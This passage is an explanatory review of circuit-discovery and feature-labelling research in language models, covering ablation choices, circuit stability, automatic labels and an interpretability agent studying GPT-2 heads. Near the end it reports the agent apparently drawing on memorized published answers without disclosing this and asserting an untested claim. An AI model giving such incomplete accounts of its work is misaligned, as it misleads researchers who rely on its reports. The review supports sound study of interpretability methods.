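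A setting can have the opposite effect in another experiment. Makou and colleagues compared keeping only the connections that ACDC had selected with keeping every outgoing connection of the selected components. Keeping every outgoing connection gave higher accuracy, by up to 85 percentage points.

The score in the last row of the table depends on whether the researcher averages before or after dividing. Suppose the whole model has a gap of 4 on one sentence and 0.5 on another, and the circuit has gaps of 3 and 1. The ratio of the averages is 2/2.25, or 89%. The average of the two ratios is (75% + 200%)/2, or 138%. As with the garden path circuits, a few sentences can dominate the result, and Miller and colleagues found individual sentences with scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

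*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) shows that such outliers are mostly harmless. Where the model's own effect was close to zero, the absolute difference between circuit and model tended to be smaller than in other cases.

The choice between zero and an average is harder to settle because the two test different things. Miller and colleagues show this on a tiny transformer that computes what share of the letters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the letters, which are the same for every input. Zeroing the connection destroys this information, so the connection has to be in the circuit. Replacing its activity with that from another input changes nothing, so the connection can be left out. An earlier comparison of three search methods treated the circuit with this connection as correct but searched by replacing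 activity, which made the methods look worse than they were. When the same ablation was used for both, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

Zeroing can also exaggerate how much more a selected set of units matters than a random set. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues zeroed the grammatical units they had selected, accuracy fell by 7.6 points, compared with 1.7 for random units. When they set the units to an average instead, the drops were 7.9 and 5.8, so most of the difference disappeared. However, they used one average for all units in all layers, which may be far from a particular unit's normal value. In GPT-2, where averages are often well away from zero, the drops from the two methods had a correlation of only 0.54, compared with at least 0.988 in five of the other models.

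### Two circuits with the same score

Even with a fixed ablation, a good score doesn't show that a circuit is the only one. Imagine a model in which two heads each send a number to the last word before the verb. Head A sends 1 if the subject is plural and −1 if it is singular. Head B does the same for the first noun in the text, whether or not it is the subject. The model adds the two numbers, limits the sum to between −1 and 1, and multiplies it by 3 to get the gap between "are" and "is".

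After "The keys to the cabinet", both heads output 1. Their sum of 2 becomes 1, and the gap is 3. After "The key to the cabinet", the gap is −3. Over a balanced set of such sentences, each head's output averages 0.

We can now test a circuit that contains only head A. With head B at its average, the sum is 1 + 0 and the gap is still 3. With both heads at their averages, the gap is 0:

faithfulness = (3 − 0) / (3 − 0) = 1

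Head B alone gets the same perfect score, although it follows a different rule. If we instead give the head outside the circuit its activity from the "key" sentence, the sum is 1 − 1 and the gap is 0. With both heads swapped, the gap is −3:

faithfulness = (0 − (−3)) / (3 − (−3)) = 0.5

A new template separates the two rules. In "Near the doors, the key", head A sends −1 and head B sends 1, so the model scores both answers equally.

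| Test | A alone | B alone | Both heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness with averages | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Faithfulness with swapping | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Gap after "Near the doors, the key" | −3 | 3 | 0 |

Only the circuit with both heads passes every test. The completeness test would also have caught the problem.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such cases in networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR in several ways, including "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a".

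They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each circuit, they listed, layer by layer, the logic gates that fitted each neuron's activity, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that implement it. They tried only two algorithms, but both passed the swapping test perfectly, in 159 placements.

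The number of explanations grew quickly with network size, from a median of 38 interpreted circuits with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. These counts treat the same algorithm in different neurons as separate explanations, so they overstate how many different algorithms fit. Networks that learned several logic functions at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four functions. Language models learn many more tasks, which may leave fewer alternative explanations.

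In GPT-2, the result still depends somewhat on the researcher's choices. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for a circuit for indirect objects, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same edges. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 edges and share only 96, about twice what two random sets of this size would share. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit gives the right name the higher score in every test sentence. The researchers then found 20 good circuits and one with only three edges, and even those three edges were replaceable.

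The researchers conclude that the model has many mechanisms for the task, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the test is too easy. A circuit passes if it ranks one name above another by any margin, and the search looks for any set of edges that can do this. The search may therefore assemble a route that the intact model hardly uses. When the researchers removed the first circuit from the model, accuracy fell to 46%, although 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges were still there. The second circuit therefore doesn't work as an independent backup, either because the edges it shares with the first are essential or because the rest of the model interferes.

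### Would another search find the same circuit?

Circuits for the same task can differ even without a penalty on overlap. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) ran EAP-IG on 100 resampled versions of each dataset, with examples drawn at random and repeats allowed. Their tasks were agreement, indirect objects and the years of a war, in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. Two circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.56. The average was 0.79 with newly generated datasets and 0.80 with paraphrased prompts, though the last figure excludes agreement, for which they wrote no paraphrases.

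Part of the variation is in the model itself. When edges in GPT-2 small were patched exactly, the effect of a typical edge varied from sentence to sentence by about half its average. When the effects were estimated from gradients, the variation was often larger than the average.

Changing the settings of the search had even larger effects in some cases. For the years task in one Llama model, one combination of settings produced a circuit that had an overlap of only 0.09 with the most typical circuit. The circuits for agreement were more stable, with overlaps of 0.53–0.96. But these circuits had at most 33 edges, and the ones for agreement gave a different answer from the model on about three quarters of the inputs. It is not surprising that circuits that barely work differ, so these figures are weak evidence about the stability of good circuits.

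A better estimate can remove some of the noise. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an activation by one average slope. Wu and colleagues instead multiply the change at each step by the slope at that step and add the results. Suppose an activation stays at 0 for four steps and rises to 2 in the fifth, and the slopes are 3, 3, 3, 3 and 0. The average slope is 2.4, so EAP-IG's estimate is 2 × 2.4 = 4.8. The new estimate is 0, which is right because the output did not respond when the activation changed. On the agreement task in GPT-2 XL, circuits from different samples overlapped at least as much with this method as with EAP-IG.

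A circuit can depend more on the method used to find it than on the task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared two methods, EAP-IG and RelP, on six tasks, including indirect objects and addition. When the units were whole heads and MLPs, the overlap between the two methods' circuits for the same task was 0.23, while the overlap between EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks was 0.56.

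They also found that the choice of units affects whether a task seems to have its own circuit. When the units were whole heads and MLPs, a median of 89% of the parts that EAP-IG found for one example recurred in at least half of the others. But ablating another task's circuit did almost as much damage as ablating the task's own. When the units were single neurons, the circuits were much more specific to their tasks, but only about 4% of the parts recurred.

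### Does new wording mean a new mechanism?

Wu and colleagues traced a separate circuit for each of 1,000 agreement sentences in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped heavily within a group but hardly at all between groups. In one case, patching a circuit that favoured plural verbs in one sentence made singular verbs more likely in another. They argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because there is no limit to the number of templates.

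Low overlap alone doesn't prove this, as the two-head example shows. Makou and colleagues recommend also running each circuit on the other circuit's inputs. Their circuits for common and rarer nouns worked on each other's inputs. To check that this test can detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. Separate ablations had shown that the two rules used different components, and the circuits for the two rules failed on each other's inputs. In the noun experiment, however, they varied word frequency and kept the templates fixed, so the result doesn't refute the claim about templates.

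Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, applied this kind of transfer test to changes of wording and content. They wrote variants of four tasks, such as indirect-object sentences with two people or with three, and compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs each circuit worked on the other's variant, in 86 only one did, and in 7 neither did. For indirect objects, the numbers were 3, 14 and 4. Both circuits therefore rarely fail, but a single circuit rarely covers every version of a task. The agreement circuit that Yao and colleagues found in Pythia-1b did better, failing clearly only when an adverb came before the verb.

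A faithful circuit can also combine different mechanisms. Rai and colleagues searched for one circuit on a dataset that was half addition and half sentences about which object is in which box. In Llama 3.1 8B, this circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as good as the circuits found for each task separately, even though the addition circuit scored −0.17 on boxes. If GPT-2 handled two agreement templates in different ways, a search on both would also combine the two mechanisms, and researchers could not tell from the faithfulness score. Rai and colleagues therefore group the examples by their edge scores before the search and find one circuit per group. They treat the groups as hypotheses about which examples share a mechanism.

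### Formal tests

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual requirements for a circuit into statistical tests. Three of them are strict:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the model should outscore each other about equally often.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the scores of what remains should be unrelated to the model's scores.
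- **Minimality:** removing any edge should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To find out how much an irrelevant edge matters, they add random paths to the circuit and remove edges from those.

The indirect-object circuit failed all three tests, and about 20% of its edges could be removed with little effect on its faithfulness. But on an easier test, it was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing up to 90% of the model's edges.

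The equivalence test is a questionable standard. A circuit whose gap is slightly too small on every sentence fails, while one whose gap is far too large on half the sentences and far too small on the rest can pass. A circuit also passes whenever there isn't enough data to show a difference, and the researchers didn't measure how often that happens.

Newer methods aim for guarantees. *Certified Circuits* (2026) repeats the search on randomly reduced versions of the dataset and leaves components undecided where the result is unclear. The remaining circuit provably stays the same under a limited number of edits to the dataset. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that a circuit behaves as required over a whole continuous range of inputs or replacement values. Neither guarantee covers a template that the researcher left out.

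A change of language is a harder test for a circuit, but whether the circuit passes depends on what the researcher requires to stay the same. Franco and colleagues studied indirect objects in four languages and found that models reuse the same components but often send language-specific signals between them. A circuit would therefore pass if it were defined by its heads, but often fail if it were defined by its signals. Gidi and colleagues found that neither accuracy nor model size fully explains how similar the agreement circuits for two languages are, so a failure to transfer doesn't just mean that the model is bad at the second language.

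The simplest check is to report several ablations. Li and Subramani repeated their experiments using averages instead of zeros and reached the same conclusions. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), which studies low-resource languages, found that two ablations gave conflicting results. When all other heads were set to zero, a comparison set of heads from outside the circuit best preserved the performance of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model in several languages. But removing that set did much less damage than removing the circuit. Zeroing the other heads may have helped by removing interference.

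### Which choices remain?

Researchers can use tests to help choose a sample size, a search method and a cut-off. They can resample the data until the circuit stops changing, and use a minimality test to drop edges that make no difference, but a person still has to set the thresholds. In their study of resampling, Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest requiring an average overlap of at least 0.8 before calling a circuit stable. The agreement circuits that Makou and colleagues found in Pythia-1b would narrowly miss this, at 0.78, even though they do nearly the same job. For a claim about what the model computes, whether each circuit works on the other's sentences is a better standard than how many edges they share.

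Choosing an ablation is only partly a technical matter, because it also depends on what the researcher wants to explain. Miller and colleagues recommend replacing activations with zeros to find out why GPT-2 expects a name after "John gave a drink to", and with averages to find out how it chooses between two names once it expects one. Both questions are reasonable, and researchers can't determine by testing which one they should ask. They also can't determine by testing whether an agreement circuit should include the parts that recognise the subject or only those that carry its number to the verb.

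The purpose of an explanation also affects whether it matters that several circuits fit. In their study of small networks, Méloux and colleagues note that an explanation may not need to be unique if it is good enough for prediction or control. But a circuit can be good enough for one and not the other. In the two-head model, head A alone predicts the verb after "The keys to the cabinet" perfectly. To make the model output "is", however, a researcher would have to swap both heads, because swapping head A alone only brings the gap to 0.

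Even with templates, someone has to anticipate what might go wrong. Grouping the examples can show that the model uses different circuits for two sentence types, but only if the dataset includes both.

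## Who decides what each part of a circuit does?

A circuit's faithfulness score doesn't depend on how people label its components. The agreement circuit in Pythia-1b would have scored the same if Yao and colleagues had labeled its ten subject neurons detectors of the ending "-s" instead of plural detectors. But the circuit is only a list of numbered components until someone states what each one does.

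### Labelling a graph by hand

Even after pruning, an attribution graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the evidence they use to label a feature in such a graph:

- passages in which the feature is active, from its strongest activations down to its weakest
- the next words it directly makes more or less likely
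- the other features it is connected to

Features near the input mostly respond to particular words, and features near the output mostly promote particular words, so both are fairly easy to label. The features in between are harder to label. The researchers sometimes started from machine-written labels, but generally found human-written ones more reliable.

Researchers next merge features into supernodes. In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features are active on "Digital", and each responds to the word in different contexts. For this prompt, only the word's first letter matters, and all three features influence the same later ones, so the researchers treated them as a unit. In another graph, they put a feature in the "Michael Jordan" group even though it is more strongly active on "synergy". A supernode therefore describes what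 its features do on one prompt, and the same features might belong in different groups on another.

Ameisen and colleagues merged features that were active in similar passages, promoted similar words or had similar connections, depending on the claim they wanted to illustrate. They tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. They did not measure how coherent their groups were and left that for readers to judge.

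With so much freedom, researchers could choose groups that fit the result they hope for. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) guarded against this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* by fixing the labels and groups before running any interventions. In the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they suppressed the "Texas" group and activated the "California" group from a similar prompt about Oakland. Claude 3.5 Haiku then answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for both labels, because only one particular city would have fit them.

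Lindsey and colleagues report that the overall picture is usually clear within one to two hours, and that validation can take longer. They got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they call this share difficult to quantify. If the unsuccessful graphs took as long, each useful one took four to eight hours of work in total. The open library for building these graphs includes an interactive interface, according to Anthropic (2025), but a person still has to spend time reading each graph.

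### One model describes, another predicts

Automatic labelling of neurons goes back to Bills and colleagues at OpenAI, who published *Language models can explain neurons in language models* in 2023. The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on a large body of text and collect the passages where a neuron is most active.
2. Show these passages and the neuron's activation on each token to a language model, the explainer, which writes a short description.
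3. Give the description to another language model, the simulator, along with passages that don't show the activations. The simulator predicts the activation on each token.
4. Compare the predictions with the real activations. A common score is their correlation.

Suppose a neuron is active only on "keys" in "The keys to the cabinet". The predictions for three possible labels might look like this:

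| | The | keys | to | the | cabinet | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| "Nouns" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.61 |
| "Plural nouns" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| "Words ending in -s" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The label "nouns" correctly scores lower because it is too broad, but the score cannot distinguish between the other two labels. Telling them apart would require a passage with a word like "children" or "always". Passages where a neuron is highly active are a poor source of such words, because words that leave the neuron inactive appear there only by chance.

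Another problem is that activations show where a neuron is active but not why. After "The keys to the cabinet", a neuron that promotes "are" is active on "cabinet" because of the earlier word "keys". An explainer that sees only "cabinet" highlighted might label the neuron "furniture". Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) note in *Circuit Insights* that explainers often produce labels as vague as "variety of words on variety of topics". To address this, they trace which earlier tokens contributed to the activation through attention heads, and show the explainer only those tokens and the ones where the feature is active. They can also mark the output words that the feature influenced.

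ADAG, the pipeline that Arora and colleagues published in April 2026, replaces the activations with attribution profiles. A neuron's profile on a prompt has two parts:

input attribution of a token = token's vector · gradient of the neuron's activation

output contribution to a word = neuron's activation × gradient of that word's score

The input part would attribute the activation at "cabinet" to "keys", and the output part would show that the neuron promotes "are". To find out how often this matters, the researchers computed input attributions for 128 random neurons in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The eight preceding tokens explained the activations well only in the first three layers.

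### Which parts belong together?

A list of several hundred labelled parts is still hard to read, so a program also has to form the supernodes. ADAG does this by comparing profiles. For two neurons, it computes the similarity of their input attributions and of their output contributions, sets negative values to zero and takes the harmonic mean:

similarity = 2 × input × output / (input + output)

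If two neurons have similarities of 0.9 on inputs and 0.1 on outputs, the ordinary average is 0.5, but the harmonic mean is 0.18. If their outputs point in opposite directions, the harmonic mean is zero. This helps in cases like the agreement circuit, where neuron 1160 and four neurons that oppose it are all active after plural subjects. If all five were in one group, their effects would partly cancel out.

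ADAG averages the similarities over many prompts and then clusters the neurons, but a researcher must choose the number of clusters. Arora and colleagues chose 64 for questions about state capitals and 20 for medical prompts. With 64 clusters, almost no pairs of neurons in the same cluster had entirely opposite outputs, compared with 10% of pairs under a standard clustering method. But the clusters were not sharply separated. Their silhouette score, which ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how much closer neurons are to their own cluster than to the next closest one, was 0.19.

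*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) uses a language model, GPT-5 mini, to group the features. GPT-5 mini first describes each transcoder feature from five passages and the words the feature promotes or suppresses. It then proposes groups for the 50 most influential features, assigns the rest in batches of 50 and finally merges or drops groups. For the grouping, it receives only the descriptions, the original prompt and the prompt's most likely continuations. It does not receive each feature's layer, word position or connections to other features, all of which people use.

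Labelling a graph this way costs about 5 cents if it has 40–80 features and about 60 cents if it has 585. Patel and colleagues could therefore label graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia prompts, which would take 1,000–2,000 hours by hand. Another language model rated how interesting each graph was. The researchers reviewed ten of the graphs and found two worth presenting. In one, Gemma 2 2B continues "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Many river features are active even though the prompt doesn't mention water, possibly because the model is already preparing for "Fork of the Flathead River".

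Fixed rules can also form the groups. In Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, a language model writes four or five short test sentences, called probes, about the concepts in the original prompt. The program records where each feature is active in them and assigns it one of four roles:

| Role | Main rule | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | Peaks on the same word in at least 80% of the probes | That word |
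| Say X | In layer 7 or later, and clearly most active on function words such as "is" | The content word that the function word leads to |
| Relationship | Active across much of the sentence | The content word with the highest activation |
| Concept | Most other features that peak on content words | The content word with the highest activation |

For the Dallas prompt, one feature is active on "is". In the probes, it is also active on "the" and "as", and in each case "capital" comes next, so the rules label it "Say (capital)" rather than as a detector of the word "is". Because the rules are fixed, a researcher can look up which threshold produced a label and change it. But a person had to set the thresholds, and Birardi and Paulo refined theirs on pilot circuits without measuring how sensitive the results are to them.

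### How do automatic labels compare with human ones?

To compare ADAG's descriptions with a person's, Arora and colleagues used eight groups of neurons that researchers had formed by hand for the Dallas question. An expert and a language model described each group from the same evidence, and simulators scored both. The table shows three of the groups and the average of all eight:

| Group | Inputs, human | Inputs, model | Outputs, human | Outputs, model |
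|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 0.925 | 0.871 | 0.951 | 0.997 |
| Say Austin | 0.665 | 0.437 | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| State | 0.933 | 0.981 | 0.477 | 0.810 |
| Average of all eight | 0.779 | 0.774 | 0.648 | 0.812 |

The model's descriptions score about as well as the expert's on inputs and much better on outputs. But the comparison favours the model, because its score is the best of 20 attempts, and the same simulator picked that attempt and scored it. In a separate test on input descriptions, going from five attempts to 20 raised the scores substantially. A fairer comparison would choose the description on one set of prompts and score it on another, or let the expert revise theirs after seeing the score. It would also use more than eight groups.

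Patel and colleagues compared their groups of features with groups made by people, using 15 graphs that came with the open circuit-tracing library. In one test, a language model gets a description of a group and ten feature descriptions, and must pick the one feature that belongs to the group. In the other, it must pick the five passages out of ten that activate features in the group.

| Groups | Right feature | Right passages |
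|---|---|---|
| Made by people | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Made by the program, top 100 features | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| Made by the program, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% |

The program's large lead on the first test is weak evidence that its groups are better, because it formed them by comparing descriptions and the test measures whether descriptions in a group resemble each other. A person might group features because they have the same effect on later features, even if their descriptions differ, and this would lower the person's score. On the second test, which uses the passages themselves, the program and the people score about the same.

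A test with a known right answer is more informative. Patel and colleagues wrote 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half with a US state as the middle step and half with a country. The program found a group for the middle step in 97. In two of the other three, it missed features that were in the graph, and in one there were none to find. Suppressing these groups lowered the probability of the right answer and doubling their activity raised it, so the model uses them. But the program's instructions seem to have been written with such questions in mind. They include keeping neighbouring states as possible competitors and removing groups such as "containment verb".

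The same method worked less well on neurons. It grouped 60% of transcoder features but only 22% of neurons, and for Burlington it found "Vermont" among the features but not among the neurons. Patel and colleagues take the difference as a sign that many neurons don't represent a clear concept. But they kept about 150 neurons per graph and only 45 features, so some of the ungrouped neurons may have mattered less to the answer.

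Birardi and Paulo did not use the simulator. They judged labels by how the labelled groups affect the model's output. They suppressed the groups for one state and amplified those for another, then checked whether the model named the second state's capital. Because people had labelled only the Dallas graph, each test tried to change the answer to Austin, starting from one of the other 49 states. The program's groups worked in 40 cases and the human ones in 38. Random features never worked, and the most influential features, chosen without labels, worked in at most six cases.

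This shows that the program's groups are useful for steering, but not that they are better than the human groups. A difference of two cases is too small to matter, and both conditions used the program's groups for the source state. For this graph, the program sorted 458 features into eight groups, while people had picked 21 features in five groups. A reader who wants to understand the graph may prefer people's smaller version, even if it explains less.

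Swapping was less successful on other facts. When the researchers tried every pair and chose the best combination of groups and strength for each, swapping worked in 73% of cases for state capitals and 78% for book authors, but only 42% for company founders and 19% for painters' first names. Random features never got above 8%, even with a similar search for the best strength.

### What does a good score show?

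A label can predict a component's activity well without describing its role in the circuit. Arithmetic is the clearest example. Ameisen and colleagues had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers along parallel paths, with one path working out the last digit and others estimating the size of the sum. When Patel and colleagues ran their program on about 200 addition problems in Gemma 2 2B, it produced 1,885 groups. Only 12 had names that described a mechanism, and most were named for a symbol, such as a plus sign or a particular digit. The arithmetic groups still scored 87% on the test of picking out the right feature.

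Patel and colleagues conclude that the scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals anything. The program may also have lacked the evidence it needed. It saw five passages per feature, whereas the people who found the parallel paths plotted each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. In these plots, a feature for numbers ending in 6 forms regular stripes, while in ordinary text it would look like a feature for miscellaneous digits. Giving the program these plots would help show how much of the failure is due to the evidence and how much to the language model.

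Automatic labels for sparse autoencoder features can score about as well on a transformer with random weights, which has learned nothing, as on a trained one, according to Birardi and Paulo's account of a 2025 paper by Heap and colleagues. A feature in a random network may well respond consistently to one word, so its label can be accurate even though no useful computation depends on the feature.

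Interventions are a better test, and they can contradict a plausible label. Arora and colleagues used ADAG on a prompt that sometimes leads Llama 3.1 8B to recommend taking five leftover pills at once. Without any intervention, 28% of the answers were harmful. The researchers then set each group's activity to zero or doubled it, with 50 answers per setting:

| Automatic label | Harmful answers, group at zero | Harmful answers, group doubled |
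|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

The first label fits the result, because removing a safety mechanism should make harmful answers more common. The last two labels don't fit, because zeroing "medication safety deflection" eliminated harmful answers and zeroing "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled them. Arora and colleagues suspect that the third group supports following instructions in general, which its label doesn't suggest.

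A likely reason is that the profiles measured each group's contribution to the first word of the answer, while the harmful advice comes later. The labels may be correct for that first word but misleading about the behaviour the researchers wanted to explain. Someone who relied on them would have expected the wrong result from two of the five interventions.

The wording of automatic labels also varies. In the results for state capitals, cluster 8 is "not[factual city answers]" in one table and "not[Phoenix Arizona]" in another, where "not" means that the neurons suppress something. The first label describes a more general mechanism than the second. Zeroing the cluster changed the probability of "Austin" by less than 0.1 percentage points, so the result on that prompt doesn't show which label is more accurate.

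Even a successful intervention tests a group of neurons more directly than it tests the name researchers gave the group. If swapping ten neurons changes "are" to "is", those neurons carry grammatical number in that sentence, whatever we call them. To test the name, a researcher has to find a case where two possible names lead to different predictions.

### Would this work for grammar?

Little of this testing covers syntax. ADAG's tests cover state capitals, a jailbreak and addition, and probe prompting has been evaluated only on facts that take two steps to recall. Four of the 15 graphs in the comparison with human groups are about sentence structure, including "The keys on the cabinet" and "The guitarist knew the song". But Patel and colleagues report only averages over all 15, and the eight they show side by side include none of these four.

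Their instructions also discourage syntactic labels. The prompt for describing features tells the model to avoid words such as "syntactic" and "noun phrase". The prompt for grouping them describes sentence-level grammar as "mostly pointless" unless the text is about it, and the instructions for proposing groups forbid grammatical ones "under any circumstances". A later stage, headed "grammar kill", dissolves any that remain. A group called "plural" might survive, since number partly concerns meaning, but one called "subject" or "relative clause" should not. Excluding grammar makes sense for the Dallas question, where features for "of" and "is" would clutter the graph, but it removes the part that needs explaining in "The girls that the teacher sees".

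Probe prompting has a similar limitation, because its rules take every name from a word in a probe. One of the garden path features that Hanna and Mueller labelled by hand is active wherever a subordinate clause could end. The rules would either name such a feature after some nearby word or leave it out because its name changes from probe to probe. The rules also rely on a list of 87 English function words, and they produced incoherent results on a French prompt until Birardi and Paulo added French function words.

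Language models may still be able to label syntax. The prompts are easy to change, and the swapping test would work well for subject-verb agreement. A program could take the groups it finds for "The girls that the teacher sees", exchange them with those for "The girl that the teacher sees" and check whether the verb after the clause changes. To separate "subject" from "plural noun", it would also need pairs in which only the second noun changes, as in "The girls that the teachers see". In those pairs, exchanging the groups for the main subject should leave the verb after the clause unchanged.

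The probes would have to vary in structure as well as topic. Someone could specify the variations in advance, or an AI agent could design new sentences based on earlier results.

### Translating activity straight into text

Researchers can also work without a circuit by training a language model to take another model's internal activity as input and describe it in ordinary language. Arora and colleagues mention *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang and colleagues, 2025) and *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen and colleagues, 2026) as alternatives to labelling circuits part by part. They expect language models to be essential either way, because even a perfect circuit has to be put into words people can understand.

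A translation can replace a circuit for some purposes. Someone who monitors a model may only need to know that it is representing a particular plan, not which heads and neurons are involved. Producing a translation is also much faster than reading a graph, which takes one or two hours, and it can be done for prompts that nobody has written a minimal pair for.

Translating a model's activity into words leaves out most of how the model makes a verb agree with its subject. Suppose a translator takes the activity at "cabinet" in "The keys to the cabinet" and outputs "the subject is plural". Like an accurate probe, this doesn't show which attention head brought the information from "keys" or whether later neurons use it. The translator is also more likely than a probe to have inferred that the subject is plural from indirect traces, because a powerful language model is better at such inference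 than a small classifier.

Researchers can still combine the two approaches, using a translation to suggest where to look and patching to test whether the information matters. If a researcher replaces the activity at "cabinet" with activity that translates as "the subject is singular", the model should switch to "is". If it does, the researcher again needs a circuit to find out which components carried the information.

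## Can AI agents do the interpretation themselves?

An AI agent is a language model that plans and runs experiments through software tools over several steps. When two labels fit equally well, it can look for more evidence, which the labelling programs described so far cannot do.

### One attention head, step by step

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay and colleagues gave this kind of work to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1. The agent doesn't search for the circuit. It starts with 20 prompts and a list of the heads and MLPs that earlier researchers had found. It studies each component separately, using tools that show where a head attends, apply the logit lens to a component's output, or patch the component. One run concerns head 9.9 in GPT-2 small, which people had labelled a name mover:

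1. The agent observes that, at the final "to", the head puts more than 0.8 of its weight on the recipient's name in several prompts, and that the head's output makes this name very likely.
2. It writes down five hypotheses. For example, the head might look for recipients after verbs of giving, for whoever is not acting, or for the first person named in "X and Y".
3. It designs experiments to separate them. It tries other verbs ("Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to"), reverses the order of the names, adds a third person and patches the head's output.
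4. It compares the results with the hypotheses, revises them, and either designs more experiments or stops.

The agent concluded that the head finds the person who is not acting and promotes that person's name after "to". It also reported that patching the head lowered the probability of the correct name by 0.08–0.16, and that the head did not respond the same way to companies.

This is a reasonable description of what the head does in these sentences, but it is wrong about the head's role in the circuit. The S-inhibition heads account for much of the preference for "Mary" over "John", because they steer the attention of 9.9. The agent attributed that preference to 9.9, probably because it studied one head at a time and had no tool for testing the path between two heads.

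The agent also concluded that the head carries structural information rather than the identity of a name, because patching did not transfer particular names. But its own logit-lens results showed that the head's output gave one particular name a probability near 1. It added that the specialisation "makes evolutionary sense", which none of its experiments tested.

### Six published circuits

Haklay and colleagues ran the agent on six circuits that people had already explained. The circuits cover indirect objects in two models, the years of a war, acronyms, the colours of objects, and which object is in which box. They range from 8 to 64 heads. Over three runs on each circuit, the agent made 6,382 tool calls in total, averaging 14.2 calls and 4.5 rounds per component. Claude then grouped the components by their descriptions.

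Another language model, GPT-5, scored the descriptions by matching each one to one of the published descriptions for that circuit. The agent came fairly close to the human labels, but it did no better than a single pass in which Claude wrote its description from a fixed set of results.

The scoring is too coarse to detect much of what the extra experiments could add, so the result does not show that they were useless. GPT-5 only had to pick the closest of two to seven descriptions. In the circuit for the years of a war, one group contains all the heads and the other all the MLPs, so a description could match the right group just by mentioning attention. The description of head 9.9 would probably match "name mover" despite its mistakes. An agent that rules out a rival explanation also scores no higher than a single pass that guesses the same label.

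### When the published label is wrong

Some of the agent's disagreements with the human labels turned out to be problems with the labels. Tigges and colleagues had called head 2.6 in Pythia-160m a previous-token head, but the agent did not find that pattern consistently. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 passages of ordinary text and found that it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

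That is far more often than chance, so the label has some basis. The head might also behave more regularly in the indirect-object sentences it was labelled for. But a reader who knew only the label would expect a much higher figure.

The circuit for tracking objects in boxes has a larger problem. Its prompts list the contents of several boxes and end with a phrase like "Box C contains the". The original researchers had labelled 40 heads in LLaMA-7B "value fetchers", which should attend to the right object and copy it. Haklay and colleagues tested all 40 on 500 examples:

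| Head | Attends most to the right object | Output favours a wrong object |
|---|---|---|
| 15.5 | 90% | 0% |
| 18.3 | 89% | 2% |
| 24.5 | 17% | 66% |
| 14.13 | 2% | 0% |

By the first measure, 28 of the 40 heads attend most to the right object in fewer than half of the examples. Some of them may contribute in another way, since heads can do a job together that few of them do reliably alone. But an agent that described head 24.5 accurately would lose points for not calling it a value fetcher.

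### Did the agent already know the answer?

Claude may also have memorized the published answers. When Haklay and colleagues asked it about the indirect-object circuit, without letting it run experiments or search the web, it listed the correct name movers, S-inhibition heads, previous-token heads and induction heads by number. Its only mistake was adding two wrong heads to the duplicate-token group. GPT-5, the judge, had also memorized parts of the circuit.

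This was easy to miss because Claude never mentioned during the analysis that it recognised the task, and it usually avoided the original paper's terms. It did not recognise the circuit for objects in boxes, but still guessed an algorithm broadly like the published one. So a model can score well on a circuit it has never read about, because there are few plausible ways to do the task.

To find out whether the agent used its experiments, Haklay and colleagues mixed each result with a randomly shuffled copy of itself:

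noisy result = (1 − α) · real result + α · shuffled result

Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.8 on "Mary" and almost none on any other word, and the shuffle moves the 0.8 to "store". With α = 0.7, the agent sees about 0.24 on "Mary" and 0.56 on "store".

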